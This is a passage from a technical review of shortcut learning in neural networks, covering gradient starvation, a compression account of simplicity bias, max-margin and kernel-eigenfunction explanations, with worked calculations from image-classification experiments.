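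The photographs separate availability from predictivity less cleanly than the generated data do. Noise and missing patches can make it harder for anyone to tell land from water, so they may make the background less predictive of the label as well as harder to use. Grey backgrounds are a better test because land and water usually remain recognisable without colour.

### A formula for the trade-off

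The theoretical part of the work by Hermann and colleagues uses the kernel regime. They ask how much the learned function changes when one feature becomes slightly larger or smaller, and take a greater change as a sign of greater reliance on that feature. In a linear network the two features have equal influence by this measure, whatever their scale. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the difference in influence has the same sign as

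(α_s · μ_s)² − (α_c · μ_c)²

The product α · μ is half the distance between the centres of the two classes along that feature in the raw input. The network therefore relies more on the feature along which the classes are farther apart, so it can rely more on a less predictive feature if that feature is amplified enough. The table gives the amplification needed when the core feature has a predictivity of 90%.

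| Predictivity of the shortcut | Amplification needed, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1.24 |
| 80% | 1.52 |
| 70% | 2.44 |
| 60% | 5.06 |

By this formula, doubling a feature's scale is enough to offset a drop from 90% to 80% in how often it predicts the label correctly. The exact thresholds are not very reliable, because the derivation replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples lie very close to the centre of their class, in which case both features would be almost perfectly predictive. The difference in influence also first appears in the ninth derivative, so it is extremely small for slight changes in scale. The proof supports the direction of the effect in ReLU networks but gives little information about its size.

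### How the amount of data changes the choice

When every cue predicts the label equally well, reliability cannot influence which cue a network relies on. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues studied this case in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), using simple drawn shapes and photographs of faces. Networks consistently favoured some cues, such as colour in the drawings and ethnicity in the faces. The researchers found that solutions based on the favoured cues take up far more of the parameter space. They explain this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. In their account, a cue with a short program corresponds to many parameter settings.

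Description length can also explain choices between cues that are not equally reliable. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the task of sending a list of labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting the labels and then the information needed to correct the rule's mistakes. For N training examples, the total length is

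total bits = L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained. A simple but unreliable rule has a small L and a large D. A complex, reliable rule has a large L and a small D. Since only the second term grows with N, the shortest description switches from the simple rule to the complex one at

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

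Suppose a background rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a bird-shape rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right. The background rule leaves 0.469 bits per label unexplained.

| Training examples | Background rule, total bits | Shape rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 519 | 2,000 |
| 4,158 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,740 | 2,000 |

The switch comes at about 4,160 examples. It would come at about 24,100 if the background were right 99% of the time, and never if the background were always right. The last result agrees with the slab experiments in which all features predicted the label perfectly, because the complex features' extra length then brought no gain in accuracy.

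Nobody can compute the shortest description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimate L from learning curves. They train a network on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicts the label, and add up how much worse it does on new examples at each stage than after full training. A rule that the network learns from few examples counts as short. Ease therefore depends on the architecture and the training method. The measure is not circular, because they obtain L by training on each feature alone, then use it to predict which feature the network will rely on when the features compete.

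The test used a version of Colored MNIST in which, unlike in the original, the digit's shape predicted the label better than its colour did. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, and those trained on larger samples relied on shape. Across variants of this experiment and of the one described below, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones and were close to them in absolute terms. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it compares only rules that use one kind of feature at a time.

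The theory also gives a more realistic interpretation of the slab experiment in which networks preferred a noisy linear feature to perfectly predictive 7-slabs. The linear feature is uninformative for 10% of examples, and each of these leaves 1 bit unexplained, for a total of about 4,000 bits over 40,000 training examples. If the 7-slab rule takes over 4,000 bits more to describe than the linear one, the networks' choice follows from the theory, and a large enough training set should reverse it. The experiment used only one training-set size, so it cannot confirm this.

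### When more data makes reliance worse

More data does not always favour the core feature, because other features may predict the training labels better. Marty and colleagues created such a case by adding a watermark to the edge of each digit image. The data came from several environments, which differed in how colour related to the label, and each environment had its own bank of random watermark patterns. A network that memorised the patterns could identify an image's environment and use the colour accordingly. This predicted the training labels better than shape alone but could fail in an environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

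Memorising arbitrary patterns takes many bits, so the theory predicts that networks will do it only when the training set is large. If the combined rule took 10,000 bits more than the shape rule and saved 0.2 bits per label, networks would switch to it at 50,000 examples. In the experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then declined as networks began to use the watermarks. Simplicity bias can therefore keep networks relying on a core feature when the unreliable alternative is more complex, and limiting the training data can preserve that reliance.

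### Low-frequency cues in texture images

Ordinary image collections also provide evidence that an easy cue can displace better ones. Şirin and colleagues studied tasks in which fine texture identifies the class, such as classifying textiles, types of ground and tissue samples under a microscope. They split each image into low-frequency components, which describe slow changes across the picture such as shading, and high-frequency components, which describe fine detail. They then removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images and trained new networks on what remained.

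Removing this information increased accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10% in all the texture tasks. For a ResNet-50 on the tissue samples, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. The gain on CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more, was only 0.6%. Networks trained on the complete images also depended heavily on the lowest frequencies. On the ground images, removing just the lowest-frequency component at test time lowered accuracy by 28%, or by 47% when the researchers reduced the images from 224 to 56 pixels across.

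As with the noisy linear feature in the slab experiments, a network does better once the easy cue is gone. The networks trained on complete images had access to all the fine detail that later gave higher accuracy, but made less use of it. Low frequencies are easy in more than one sense. They carry most of an image's intensity variation, and they consist of a few smooth patterns, whereas fine texture involves many small ones. The experiment does not show which of these matters more.

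Part of the gain may come from reduced noise. Lighting and camera effects vary from picture to picture, and some of that variation may be unrelated to the label. Removing it would then help even if the networks had not used it as a cue. The loss of accuracy when a component disappears at test time does not rule out this explanation, because a network may perform badly on such images simply for being unlike its training data.

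Removing low frequencies from the ground images had mixed effects on classifiers built on large pretrained networks. Accuracy rose by up to 1.5% with DINOv2, stayed about the same at first with the much larger DINOv3, and fell sharply with CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text. Low frequencies were therefore not a worse cue for every network. How much a network gains from other features depends on what it has already learned.

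### When the more reliable feature loses

A network is most likely to rely on an easy cue over a more reliable feature when the cue makes few mistakes, because only those mistakes push the network to learn anything harder. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. By the formula from Marty and colleagues, a background rule leaves at most about 1,400 bits unexplained over the whole training set. If a rule for recognising the birds takes more than that many extra bits to describe, compared with the background rule, a network should rely on the background. Pretraining can change the outcome on the same data, because a network that already represents feathers and beaks needs fewer additional bits to use them.

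The results on scale and area suggest that a network can be much more likely to learn one of two cues even when both are equally reliable and have equally simple boundaries. A large background has an advantage over a small bird even if both are equally easy to describe in words. This advantage should be greater in deeper networks and smaller when the core feature fills more of the image. If the core feature also has no linear relation to the label, as with a slab, the first training steps give it almost no weight.

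The two accounts make different predictions for very large training sets. The compression theory predicts that networks eventually rely on the best predictor of the training labels, however complex it is. In the kernel calculation by Hermann and colleagues, the bias towards the larger feature remains even though the calculation uses the full data distribution rather than a finite sample. That may be an artefact, since their approximation reduces the ReLU network to combinations of two functions, which cannot capture finer corrections. The textile task is weak practical evidence that the bias persists with more data. Its training set had 245,000 images, far more than any of the slab experiments, and networks still became more accurate when the low frequencies were missing. Repeating the experiment with two hidden numbers on ever larger training sets would distinguish the accounts, because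 the compression theory predicts that the shortcut bias would shrink towards zero and the kernel calculation predicts that it would level off above zero.

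## How learning one feature weakens the signal for the others

With cross-entropy loss, an example with margin m has a weight of 1/(1 + exp(m)) in the gradient, which is close to 0.5 at the start of training. Suppose one feature always predicts the label correctly, and the network has learned it well enough to give every example a margin of 5. Each weight has then fallen to about 0.0067, a 75th of its starting value, and at a margin of 9.2 it is about 0.0001. The network has to learn any remaining feature from this much weaker signal, however well that feature predicts the label.

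The same factor multiplies the cue's own gradient, so the signals for all features weaken together. The cue has an advantage because the network learned it while the signal was still strong.

### A perfect cue in a linear model

A linear model with two inputs isolates the effect. Let the cue have size 10 and the core feature size 1, and let both always have the same sign as the label. If their parameters are w₁ and w₂, every example has the margin m = 10w₁ + w₂. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the parameters at the rates

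w₁′ = 10/(1 + exp(m)) and w₂′ = 1/(1 + exp(m))

If both parameters start at zero, w₁ is always ten times w₂, and the core feature supplies 1/101 of the margin. Without the cue, w₂′ would have the same formula, but m would include only the core feature's contribution. Any difference in how far w₂ grows therefore comes from the weights of the examples. In the table, time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

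| Training time | Core feature's contribution to the margin, no cue | The same, beside the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.114 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.182 |

At training time 1,000, the core feature contributes about 60 times less than it would have without the cue. Training a thousand times longer raises its contribution only from 0.114 to 0.182. The contribution keeps growing but never catches up. Under the hinge loss, it would stop growing once the margin reached 1, when it would be about 0.01.

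### Exceptions preserve part of the signal

The result changes if the cue sometimes fails. Suppose it is right for 95% of examples, and the network relies on it alone, so that the margin is γ when the cue is right and −γ when it is wrong. The average loss is

0.95 · log(1 + exp(−γ)) + 0.05 · log(1 + exp(γ))

This is lowest when exp(γ) = 19, which gives γ = log 19, or about 2.94. A larger margin would cost more on the exception examples than it saved on the others. At this point, the examples on which the cue is right have a weight of 0.05 each, and the exceptions have a weight of 0.95. For a core feature of size 1 that is always right, the remaining signal is the average weight:

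0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

The signal has fallen to 19% of its starting value of 0.5, so the core feature grows about five times more slowly than it would have without the cue. Half of the remaining signal comes from the exceptions, which make up only 5% of the examples.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived the general form in *Complexity Matters*. They assume that one part of the network uses the cue at its best margin, which is log(p/(1 − p)) if the cue is right with probability p, and that the rest still outputs values close to zero. The core feature's gradient then falls to 4p(1 − p) times what it would be if the cue were unrelated to the label.

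| Cue is right for | Best margin | Signal left for the core feature | Share of the starting signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.180 | 36% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.095 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

Starvation is therefore mild when a cue is moderately reliable and severe only when it is almost always right. It also eases as the core feature grows. With a cue that is right 95% of the time, the core feature starts with 19% of the signal it would have without the cue. Once the core feature contributes a margin of 2, that share rises to 37%, according to the formula Qiu and colleagues give for this later stage.

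The calculation assumes that the network cannot recognise individual exceptions. In a finite training set it often can, and Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds networks did. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, their weights fall and they no longer limit the cue's margin on the remaining images. That margin can then grow beyond 2.94, and the rest of the signal fades too. How much protection the exceptions give therefore depends on whether the network learns the core feature before it memorises them. In the slab experiment with a noisy linear feature, memorising seems to have come first.

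### The 2018 derivation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation for a case in which the easy feature is the more frequent one. In their setup, every example of one class contains the frequent feature, and a fraction r of them also contains a rarer one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so the presence of either one is enough to identify the class.

Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. In the simplest version, a single hidden unit responds to the class. Let a be the unit's response to the frequent feature, b its response to the rarer feature and v its output weight. An example with both features has the logit v(a + b), and an example with only the frequent feature has the logit v · a. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the two responses at the rates

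a′ = r · v/(1 + exp(v(a + b))) + (1 − r) · v/(1 + exp(v · a))

b′ = r · v/(1 + exp(v(a + b)))

The two equations share their first term, which comes from the examples that contain both features. The equation for the frequent feature has a second term, which comes from the examples in which that feature appears alone. The response a appears in the denominator of b′, so the response to the rarer feature grows more slowly as the network gets better at using the frequent one.

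To find out how far the rarer feature can get, Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared the two growth rates. Since b is positive, the fraction v/(1 + exp(v · a)) is at least as large as v/(1 + exp(v(a + b))). The second term of a′ is therefore at least (1 − r)/r times b′, and adding the shared term gives

a′ ≥ b′/r

If b starts at no more than r · a, it never exceeds r · a.

Now let training stop when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − d, where d is the allowed error. The examples with only the frequent feature are the last to reach this level, and they reach it when v · a = log((1 − d)/d). At that moment v · b is at most r times this value. For an input that contains only the rarer feature, the probability of the correct class is then at most

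1/(1 + exp(−r · log((1 − d)/d)))

If 10% of the examples contain the rarer feature and the allowed error is 0.0001, the logarithm is 9.21, a tenth of it is 0.921, and the limit is 72%.

| Share of examples with the rarer feature | Highest possible probability, allowed error 1% | Allowed error 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A rare feature would be slow to learn even without competition, so starvation might not explain all of this shortfall. The equations can separate the two effects if the output weight is held at 1 and both responses start at zero. With r = 0.1, the probability for the rarer feature alone is about 66% when the frequent feature reaches 99.99%. If the frequent feature were missing from the data, the rarer one would reach about 99.9% in the same training time, so almost all of the shortfall comes from starvation.

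But the theorem describes a network at the moment training stops. The rate b′ is always positive, so the response to the rarer feature keeps growing with further training, and the limit approaches 100% as the allowed error approaches zero. The growth is extremely slow. In the version with a fixed output weight, training ten thousand times longer raises the probability for the rarer feature from about 66% to about 75%. Mathematically, the network eventually learns the feature, but in practice the delay may be hard to distinguish from never learning it.

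The theorem also concerns the network's confidence, not its accuracy. A network that assigns 72% probability to the correct label still classifies the input correctly, although Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe it as unable to classify an input that has only the rarer feature. The weakness would cause errors when features conflict, for example if an input combined the rarer feature of one class with the frequent feature of the other.

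The proof needs strong assumptions about the data and the starting parameters. Inputs of the same class must point in broadly similar directions, inputs of different classes must not, and each hidden unit must respond to only one class at the start. The frequent feature must also begin with an advantage. An appendix removes this last condition, but the formula then has an extra term, which is small when the initial parameters are small.

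Tachet des Combes and colleagues thought that starvation might partly explain why networks do well on new data, since a network that relies mainly on frequent features learns less from the peculiarities of single examples. But they thought such a network would transfer poorly to data in which an informative but rare feature appears on its own.

### Bright dogs and dark cats

They tested the idea with the altered pet pictures. The original collection has 12,500 photographs of each animal. In the altered version, every pixel of a cat picture has a value between 0 and 127, and every pixel of a dog picture between 128 and 255. They trained a network similar to VGG16, a standard image classifier, without any regularisation. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and altered test pictures, but only 43.2% on unaltered test pictures, which is worse than guessing.

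In *Gradient Starvation*, a convolutional network with only four layers told cats from dogs with 95.2% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The network clearly relied on brightness, even though the pictures still contained ears, muzzles and whiskers, which networks can learn to use.

The experiment does not show why the network relied on brightness. Tachet des Combes and colleagues concluded that the most frequent feature had starved the others, but they did not examine the network's internal features or measure gradients. The network might have learned animal shapes without using them. The unaltered pictures also use the full range of pixel values, which gives them about twice the contrast of any training picture. This could have disrupted shape detectors that worked on the altered pictures.

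The experiment also does not isolate frequency as the reason the brightness cue is easy to learn, because the cue is large-scale and has a very simple boundary besides being frequent. The pixel ranges of the two classes do not overlap, so a network could classify every altered picture from a single pixel.

### Two moons

Pezeshki and colleagues began *Gradient Starvation* with an example in which they varied how well the easy cue separates the classes. The data are points in a plane, arranged in two interleaved crescents, one for each class. In one arrangement, no straight line can separate the crescents. In the other, the crescents are shifted slightly apart, so that a straight line fits through a narrow gap between them.

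A ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary for the first arrangement, using both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. For the second, it learned an almost straight boundary very close to the points and barely used their vertical position. It still did not learn a curved boundary with longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network), the Adam optimiser, a different architecture or a different coordinate system.

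The weights on the examples can explain this. When the crescents overlap horizontally, a rule based on horizontal position gets some points wrong. These points keep large weights, so the network still gets a signal about vertical position. After the shift, horizontal position alone can give every point a positive margin, and the signal about vertical position fades as the margins grow.

In the second arrangement, the network is very confident about points close to its decision boundary, so a small change to an input could reverse a confident answer.

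Comparing the two arrangements shows that the network can learn vertical position but relies on it less when horizontal position is sufficient. The comparison does not prove that fading gradients are the cause. A general preference for the simplest boundary that separates the training points would produce the same two pictures, because a straight boundary can separate the points only in the second arrangement.

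### Features as directions in the kernel regime

For their theory, Pezeshki and colleagues used the kernel regime, in which the logits are a linear function of the parameters. For each training example, they took the gradient of the logit at the start of training and multiplied it by the label. These gradients form the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into separate patterns, each with its own strength:

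matrix = U · S · Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a direction in parameter space, and they call this direction a feature. Its strength sⱼ is the corresponding entry of the diagonal matrix S. The entry uᵢⱼ of U says how much of feature j is present in example i, and it can be negative. The network's response to feature j adds up the margins of all the examples, weighted by these amounts:

zⱼ = u₁ⱼ · m₁ + u₂ⱼ · m₂ + …

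A feature in this sense does not have to be something a person would recognise. If bright pictures in a training set also tend to show dogs, a single direction could combine brightness with the shape of a muzzle. The directions are fixed before training begins, so learning a feature can only mean responding more strongly to a pattern that was present from the start. In an ordinary network, by contrast, training also changes the internal representation.

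The loss is cross-entropy, summed over the examples, plus a weight-decay term of λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters. To find its minimum, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced an extra variable q between 0 and 1 for each example. They used the fact that, for any such q,

log(1 + exp(−m)) ≥ H(q) − q · m

where H(q) = −q · log q − (1 − q) · log(1 − q). The two sides are equal exactly when q = 1/(1 + exp(m)). At a margin of 2, for instance, q is 0.119, H(q) is 0.365, and the right side is 0.365 − 0.238 = 0.127, which is the cross-entropy loss at that margin. Minimising the loss over the parameters then becomes equivalent to maximising another expression over the values of q. This second form is called the dual problem, and q is the dual variable.

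At the optimum, the dual variable is the weight of the example in the gradient. Starvation then has a simple expression, because the final response to a feature is

zⱼ = (sⱼ²/λ) · (u₁ⱼ · q₁ + u₂ⱼ · q₂ + …)

The network's response to a feature depends on the feature's strength and on how much weight the examples containing it still have in the gradient. If another feature raises the margins of those examples, their weights fall, and the response can fall too.

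### The 2021 theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation as a fall in the final response to one feature when another feature becomes stronger. The printed definition repeats an index by mistake, but the theorem gives the intended form. If s₁ is greater than s₂, then under the theorem's assumptions

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

The strength of feature 2 does not change, but the network responds to it less as feature 1 gets stronger.

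The theorem covers two features and two examples, or two blocks of examples that each behave like a single example. Each example contains mainly its own feature, plus a small amount δ of the other, which has a negative sign in one of the two examples. If δ were zero, strengthening one feature would not change the response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues solved the δ = 0 case using an approximation that holds when the dual variables are small, then calculated the first-order effect of a small δ. Because the second example contains a little of feature 1, strengthening that feature raises the example's margin and reduces the signal from which the network learns feature 2. The resulting starvation, measured as the fall in the response to feature 2, is proportional to δ.

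*Gradient Starvation* also reports a small experiment with stronger coupling, in which the first example contains 0.8 of feature 1 and −0.6 of feature 2, and the second contains 0.6 of feature 1 and 0.8 of feature 2. The strength of feature 2 stays at 2, while that of feature 1 varies from 2 to 6. A web page accompanying the paper extends the range to 8. The table gives the end points for λ = 1, calculated from the optimality conditions without the small-coupling approximation.

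| Strength of feature 1 | Final response to feature 1 | Final response to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 4.27 | 0.127 |

Making feature 1 four times as strong reduces the response to feature 2 by about 40%. Under the formal definition, any reduction counts as starvation, however small. The theorem therefore shows only that a strong feature reduces the network's final response to a weaker one, not that it prevents the network from learning the weaker one.

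The argument depends on weight decay. Without it, a model that can classify every training example correctly can always lower the loss further by making all its margins larger, so there is no finite end point at which to compare responses. With weight decay, the model stops where larger parameters would increase the penalty by more than they reduce the loss.

### End points and training histories

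The theorem compares the final states of models trained on different data and does not follow the gradient during training. The dual problem has its own equation for how q changes over time, but Pezeshki and colleagues explain that this path can differ from that of gradient descent on the parameters, and only the end points are guaranteed to match.

In a linear model with weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so any method that reaches it gives the same responses, even one that learned the weak feature first. The reduced response to feature 2 therefore comes from the balance between classification loss and weight decay, not from the order of learning. Because feature 1 raises the margins, a stronger response to feature 2 would lower the classification loss by less than it would raise the weight decay penalty. The theorem is therefore limited as evidence for the usual explanation, in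 which the network learns the easy feature first and thereby removes the signal for the others.

The 2018 equations do describe learning over time and don't need weight decay, but their result depends on when training stops. The two derivations therefore only partly support each other. In both, the weight of examples that another feature already classifies falls, but neither proves that an ordinary deep network stops learning harder features.

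Pezeshki and colleagues used their analysis to motivate spectral decoupling, a penalty on squared logits. They argue that the mechanism extends to more than two features. Their other experiments use networks outside the kernel regime. Puli and colleagues object that the theorem's assumptions exclude even their own simple linear example of shortcut learning.

Later work in the kernel regime also finds that strong features keep their influence after training. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear networks on clustered data in which some clusters had many more examples than others. They found that shortcuts arising from this imbalance correspond to the strongest features of the kernel. The bias toward these features remained when they controlled the output margin, and experiments with a two-layer ReLU network and a ResNet-18 gave similar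 results. They conclude that training's tendency to maximise the margin cannot be the only major cause of shortcut learning.

### Measuring the loss of signal

Observing starvation directly would require measuring, at each training step, the part of the gradient that strengthens the network's use of the core feature, and comparing networks trained with and without the easy cue. This is easy in the linear model with two inputs, because a single parameter determines how much the model uses the core feature. A deep network has no such parameter, and the parameter updates that would improve its use of animal shape keep changing during training.

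The evidence in the founding papers is less direct. Pezeshki and colleagues plotted the responses to two features during training on the two crescents, and the second response was lower when a straight line could separate the classes. Şirin and colleagues point out that the theoretical analysis does not explicitly show gradients diminishing over iterations. They attribute their own networks' weak use of fine texture to starvation by low-frequency features, but they infer this from accuracies rather than measuring it.

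Qiu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured how long networks took to learn the same core feature with and without a predictive cue. The cue and the core feature were parities of separate groups of input bits. In one typical setting, the cue depended on 4 bits and the core feature on 10, which made the cue much easier to learn. The core feature always gave the correct label, and the experimenters chose how often the cue agreed with that label. They trained two-layer networks of 100 units with cross-entropy and supplied fresh examples throughout, so the networks could not reduce the loss by memorising exceptions.

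The researchers counted the training passes needed for the network's answers to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data. Simpler or more reliable cues caused longer delays, and even a cue almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Reliability made little difference up to a certain level, above which the delay rose steeply. But the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the cue was right 99% of the time.

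Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the steep rise. The cue's gradient starts out larger than the core feature's only if the cue is reliable enough, and hidden units that have learned a very reliable cue are hard to retrain. The formula 4p(1 − p) may also explain part of the rise. If learning time is inversely proportional to the signal, a cue that is right 75% of the time lengthens training by a third, and one that is right 99% of the time makes it about 25 times as long.

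These delays are consistent with gradient starvation, but weaker gradients may not be their only cause. According to Qiu and colleagues' analysis, units that have specialised in the cue can stop receiving any gradient for the core feature, which leaves fewer units to learn it. They note that a small network might then never learn the core feature. Measuring how long a network takes to learn the core feature does not distinguish this loss of capacity from a weaker signal across the whole network.

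Image experiments show a similar dependence on the cue's reliability. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured border that predicted the class. After 200 passes through the data, networks trained with more reliable borders were less accurate on clean images. When the border was always right, accuracy was 10.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The paper attributes this to the different parameter sizes that the shortcut and the core features require, so it does not treat the result as a test of starvation. The pattern still matches what the arithmetic predicts, because a perfect border leaves no exceptions to maintain the signal for the objects in the photographs.

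## Explanations that do not rest on starvation

In the linear model with a perfect cue of size 10 and a perfect core feature of size 1, the core feature supplies 1/101 of the margin throughout training. The same fraction can be derived without considering training. Among all pairs of parameters that give every example a margin of 1, the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 10/101 for the cue and 1/101 for the core feature, so the core feature again supplies 1/101 of the margin. A network may therefore make little use of a feature because of the kind of solution that training favours, rather than because the feature's gradient shrank during training. Researchers have proposed explanations of this kind based on large margins, the strongest directions of the network's kernel, and how many parameter settings implement each solution.

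### Large margins

If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, its parameters keep growing under cross-entropy, but their proportions settle. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that these proportions approach those of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared parameters among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Puli and colleagues build on this theorem to argue that the tendency toward the maximum-margin classifier causes shortcut learning.

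Their main experiment used the linear data with 300 coordinates: a large shortcut that is usually right in training and usually wrong in the test, a small core feature that is always right, and 298 coordinates of noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about 10⁻⁹ and the model classified every training example correctly, but test accuracy was below 40%. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, and on about 30% of those where it disagreed.

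The model had fitted the training exceptions by memorising their noise. New exceptions have different noise, so this memorisation did not help, and the model usually answered according to the shortcut.

The researchers construct such a solution to show that it can have smaller parameters than one based on the core feature. Let there be k exceptions, d noise coordinates and a shortcut of size B. The core feature gets a weight of zero and the shortcut a weight of 1/B, so the shortcut adds 1 to the margin of each ordinary example and subtracts 1 from that of each exception. The noise weights are 2/d times the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

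An exception's own noise vector is part of this sum, and its squared length is about d. The noise therefore adds about 2 to the exception's margin, which brings it to 1. For an ordinary example, the noise adds or subtracts a random amount of typical size 2√(k/d), which is small when the noise coordinates far outnumber the exceptions. The sum of squared parameters is about

4k/d + 1/B²

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so the sum of its squared weights is 1. With 10 exceptions, 10,000 noise coordinates and a shortcut of size 10, the memorising classifier needs a sum of only 0.014.

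The theorem extends this comparison to every classifier that relies more on the core feature than on the shortcut. By the theorem, the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut, with high probability, if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the n training examples, the shortcut is large enough, and the number of coordinates is at least C · k · log(3n) for some constant C. Its accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%.

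The experiment does not meet these conditions. With about 100 exceptions and 298 noise coordinates, the memorising classifier's squared weights sum to about 1.35, more than a classifier using only the core feature would need. The proof's constants put C at over 5 million, so 1,000 examples with 100 exceptions would require billions of coordinates.

Such constants are usually far from the best possible, so a direct estimate of the maximum-margin classifier is more informative. For noise drawn from a normal distribution, a standard approximation says that noise weights with a total length of r can give each example i a margin of at least tᵢ if

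Σᵢ E[max(0, tᵢ/r + g)²] ≤ number of noise coordinates

where g is a standard normal number and E denotes the average over g. Minimising the sum of squared parameters under this condition, for 1,000 examples with 100 exceptions, gives the estimates below. The last column shows what Puli and colleagues observed after training.

| Coordinates | Margin from the core feature | Margin from the shortcut, when right | Estimated test accuracy | Observed test accuracy |
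|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | almost 100% | below 40% |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.62 | about 50% | about 50%, with slight weight decay |

The estimate for 800 coordinates supports their argument. The maximum-margin classifier relies slightly more on the shortcut, even though the model has fewer parameters than training examples. This matters because other researchers had attributed shortcut learning partly to models having more parameters than examples.

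With 300 coordinates, however, the maximum-margin classifier would do well on the test data, and the trained model was far from that classifier. At a loss of 10⁻⁹, a typical example has a weight of about a billionth in the gradient, so the core feature's parameter could hardly grow. This looks more like starvation than a preference for large margins, although the choice of optimiser could also have affected the path training took. The maximum-margin theorem describes the limit of training, and 50,000 passes may be far too few to get close to it.

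A nonlinear network failed in a similar way. Puli and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units on 3,000 examples with 100 coordinates each. After 40,000 passes, its training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰, but its test accuracy was still under 40%.

The objection to the 2021 starvation theorem is that it assumes the inner product of two different examples is close to zero. In the linear data, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 101, plus or minus about 17 from the noise. The objection is correct about the theorem, but cross-entropy still gives examples less weight in the gradient once they are well classified, whatever the geometry of the data.

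Puli and colleagues also discuss a related result by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021), who studied linear models with more parameters than examples and identified geometric properties of the data that make a maximum-margin classifier give some weight to a shortcut. But a nonzero weight is not always harmful. In the run with 200 coordinates, the trained model used the shortcut to some extent and still classified every test example correctly.

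### Dominant kernel directions

Lim and colleagues explain shortcut learning through the strongest directions of the kernel. Their theory of linear networks uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. In their clustered data, the large clusters are associated with the shortcut, and the small ones contain the exceptions.

In the kernel regime with squared error, the error along each eigendirection of the kernel shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the direction's eigenvalue and t is time. No other direction appears in this formula, so learning one direction does not slow learning another. However, two features that always occur together form a single direction, so the network learns them in a fixed mixture.

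The results are simplest when the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another. Suppose a cluster contains a fraction π of the examples, its centre is at distance c from the origin, and s is the average variance within clusters along any one direction. Lim and colleagues derive an eigenvalue of s + πc² and a final weight, ignoring its sign, of

πc / (s + πc²)

The table compares a cluster that holds 95% of the examples with one that holds 5%, both with c = 1.

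| Variance within clusters | Learning speed, large cluster relative to small | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 times | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 16 times | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 7 times | 0.90 | 0.33 |

If the clusters have no variance, the network learns the large cluster's direction much sooner but eventually fits both centres exactly. With variance, part of the large cluster's advantage remains however long training lasts, because each weight also multiplies the random scatter along its direction, which adds error on all examples. If the direction helps with only 5% of them, the added error exceeds the benefit at a smaller weight. The variance therefore limits the weights as weight decay does, even without an explicit penalty.

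The formula for the final weights describes the linear function that minimises squared error, so it does not depend on the kernel regime. However, it requires cluster centres to be at similar distances from the origin. A large cluster with a centre close to the origin could have a small eigenvalue but a large final weight, in which case the kernel's strongest directions would no longer be the most influential.

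Lim and colleagues then consider what happens when a penalty of (λ/2)f² keeps the logit f small, where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Near zero, the cross-entropy loss is approximately log 2 − yf/2. Adding the penalty gives, up to a constant,

(λ/2) · (f − y/(2λ))²

This is squared error with the label scaled down, so a very strong penalty gives the same relative weights as squared error. If squared error favours the large clusters, keeping the margins small does not remove that preference.

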